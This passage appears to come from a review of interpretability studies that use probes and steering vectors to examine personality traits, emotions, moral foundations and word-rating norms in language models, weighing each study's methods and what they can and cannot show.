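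Across these and other psychological traits, linear probes reached perfect test accuracy in every case on the yes-or-no states, but in only 0.6% of cases on the spoken statements. Blas and colleagues therefore built their probe directions from the yes-or-no states. They compared these directions with differences between class averages and counted how often each had the strongest effect, counting ties for both.

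| Direction | Hidden states | Wins, multiple choice (%) | Wins, open-ended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso-type probes | yes or no | 19.1–19.6 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Ridge-type probes | yes or no | 27.0–27.7 | 2.0–2.1 |
| Difference of averages | yes or no | 28.6 | 1.2 |
| Difference of averages | spoken statement | 47.3 | 89.5 |

The perfectly accurate probes almost never had the strongest effect on open-ended text, probably because they had learned to distinguish "Yes" from "No". Counting how often each method had the strongest effect doesn't show how much weaker the probes' effect was. Blas and colleagues also blame regularisation for distorting the probes' directions, but their table gives this little support, since the difference of averages from the same yes-or-no states did no better. They did not steer with probes built from the spoken statements, so the comparison doesn't show whether ridge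 probes would still do worse than the most successful method if both used the same data.

Steering with the best direction beat an established method of prompting for personality in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%, as judged by GPT-5.1. The trait score also tended to change linearly with steering strength, with a straight line explaining at least 85% of the variation in 89% of the steered trends. But steering one trait also changed the others, often in combinations that don't match the usual human pattern.

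Frising and Balcells may have found weaker effects than Blas and colleagues because the two teams steered differently. Blas and colleagues changed the hidden state at every token of the answer and raised the strength until the text stopped being fluent, while Frising and Balcells changed it only at the last token of the prompt. When Blas and colleagues steered at fewer tokens, the effect weakened.

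### Emotion without emotion words

Texts for emotion probes usually name the emotion, as in "I was devastated". A probe or steering vector built from them may track the word instead of the situation, a problem that *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) calls keyword contamination. For *Whether, Not Which* (2026), Keeman wrote 96 short scenes that each convey one of eight emotions without naming it, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and an urn nearby. Using six Llama and Gemma models, he compared these scenes with 80 texts that contain emotion words.

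Linear probes distinguished the emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly, starting in the early layers. Probes for the specific emotion reached an AUROC of .93 to .99 on the scenes and about 1 on the texts with emotion words. To test whether the model uses this information, Keeman copied the hidden state just before the model's answer from one text to another and counted a success when the answer shifted towards the first text's emotion. At the best layers, this succeeded 75% to 87.5% of the time within the texts with emotion words and 45% to 62.5% within the scenes, compared with 12.5% by chance.

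Keeman also copied states from texts with emotion words into scenes with a different emotion, for example from a rage text into a grief scene. All 17 pairs succeeded in each of the three models he tabulates. He concludes that the copied state carries a general signal that something emotional is happening, and that the model then identifies the scene's own emotion. This conclusion doesn't fit his definition of success. If the answers shifted towards rage, the copied state carried the specific emotion, but under his conclusion the answers should have stayed with grief. The experiment shows that the state before the answer matters, but replacing the whole state can't show which direction in it was responsible.

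### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have usable directions for these foundations. For each foundation, they took about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average hidden state for contrasting scenarios from the average for that foundation. They then added these vectors to the hidden states of 14 models while the models filled in a moral questionnaire.

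In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score on questions about that foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength (R² of at least .90). The researchers had chosen each model's layer by how regularly the score responded, which makes a linear result more likely. Steering also shifted answers about personal values and political ideology in the way psychologists would expect from people, whose concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity goes with conservatism. This result is more convincing than the one on the moral questionnaire, because the scenarios used to build the steering vectors were about moral violations, not politics.

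A rise in the care score could still come from a vector that raises every moral score. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tested for this in OLMo-2 7B by removing the direction for a single moral foundation. This harmed the model's continuations about that foundation more than those about the others, and the gap grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. The test used 48 prompts and had no control for general damage to the model, and the paper calls it preliminary.

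### Interventions for word ratings

Researchers have rarely tested profiles of word norms in this way. Tikhomirova and Wulff's scores measure only what a probe can read, and the intervention studies on emotion, morality and personality used sentences or longer texts rather than ratings of single words.

To test whether a model uses valence, a researcher could ask it to rate the pleasantness of words, then remove the direction that covaries with valence at one layer and see whether its ratings agree less with people's. Removing random directions would control for the damage that removing any direction might cause. Removing the valence direction should also leave the model's ratings of concreteness the same. A clear result would apply only to rating words. Testing whether the model uses valence to continue ordinary text would require measuring its next-word predictions.

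For some norms, it isn't obvious how an intervention should change the model's behaviour. Steering a hidden state towards a higher age of acquisition might make the model produce rarer words, but so might steering it towards lower word frequency.

### Representing a concept and having the trait

If a probe can predict a valence norm from a model's hidden states, the model encodes something about how people rate words. This alone doesn't show whether the model has feelings, because a model needs information about grief to continue a story about a funeral, whether or not it can grieve.

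The same goes for personality. Frising and Balcells could read the traits of 406 characters from a single model, so the readings describe the character in the prompt rather than the model's own personality. Evidence that the model itself has a trait would have to come from behaviour that stays consistent across many situations where nobody has asked it to play a part.

Steering can show that a direction influences what a model writes, but we can't infer from this what the model feels, if it feels anything. Yu and colleagues changed a model's answers on a questionnaire by raising its care score. Blas and colleagues steered a model towards neuroticism, and a judge rated the resulting text as neurotic.
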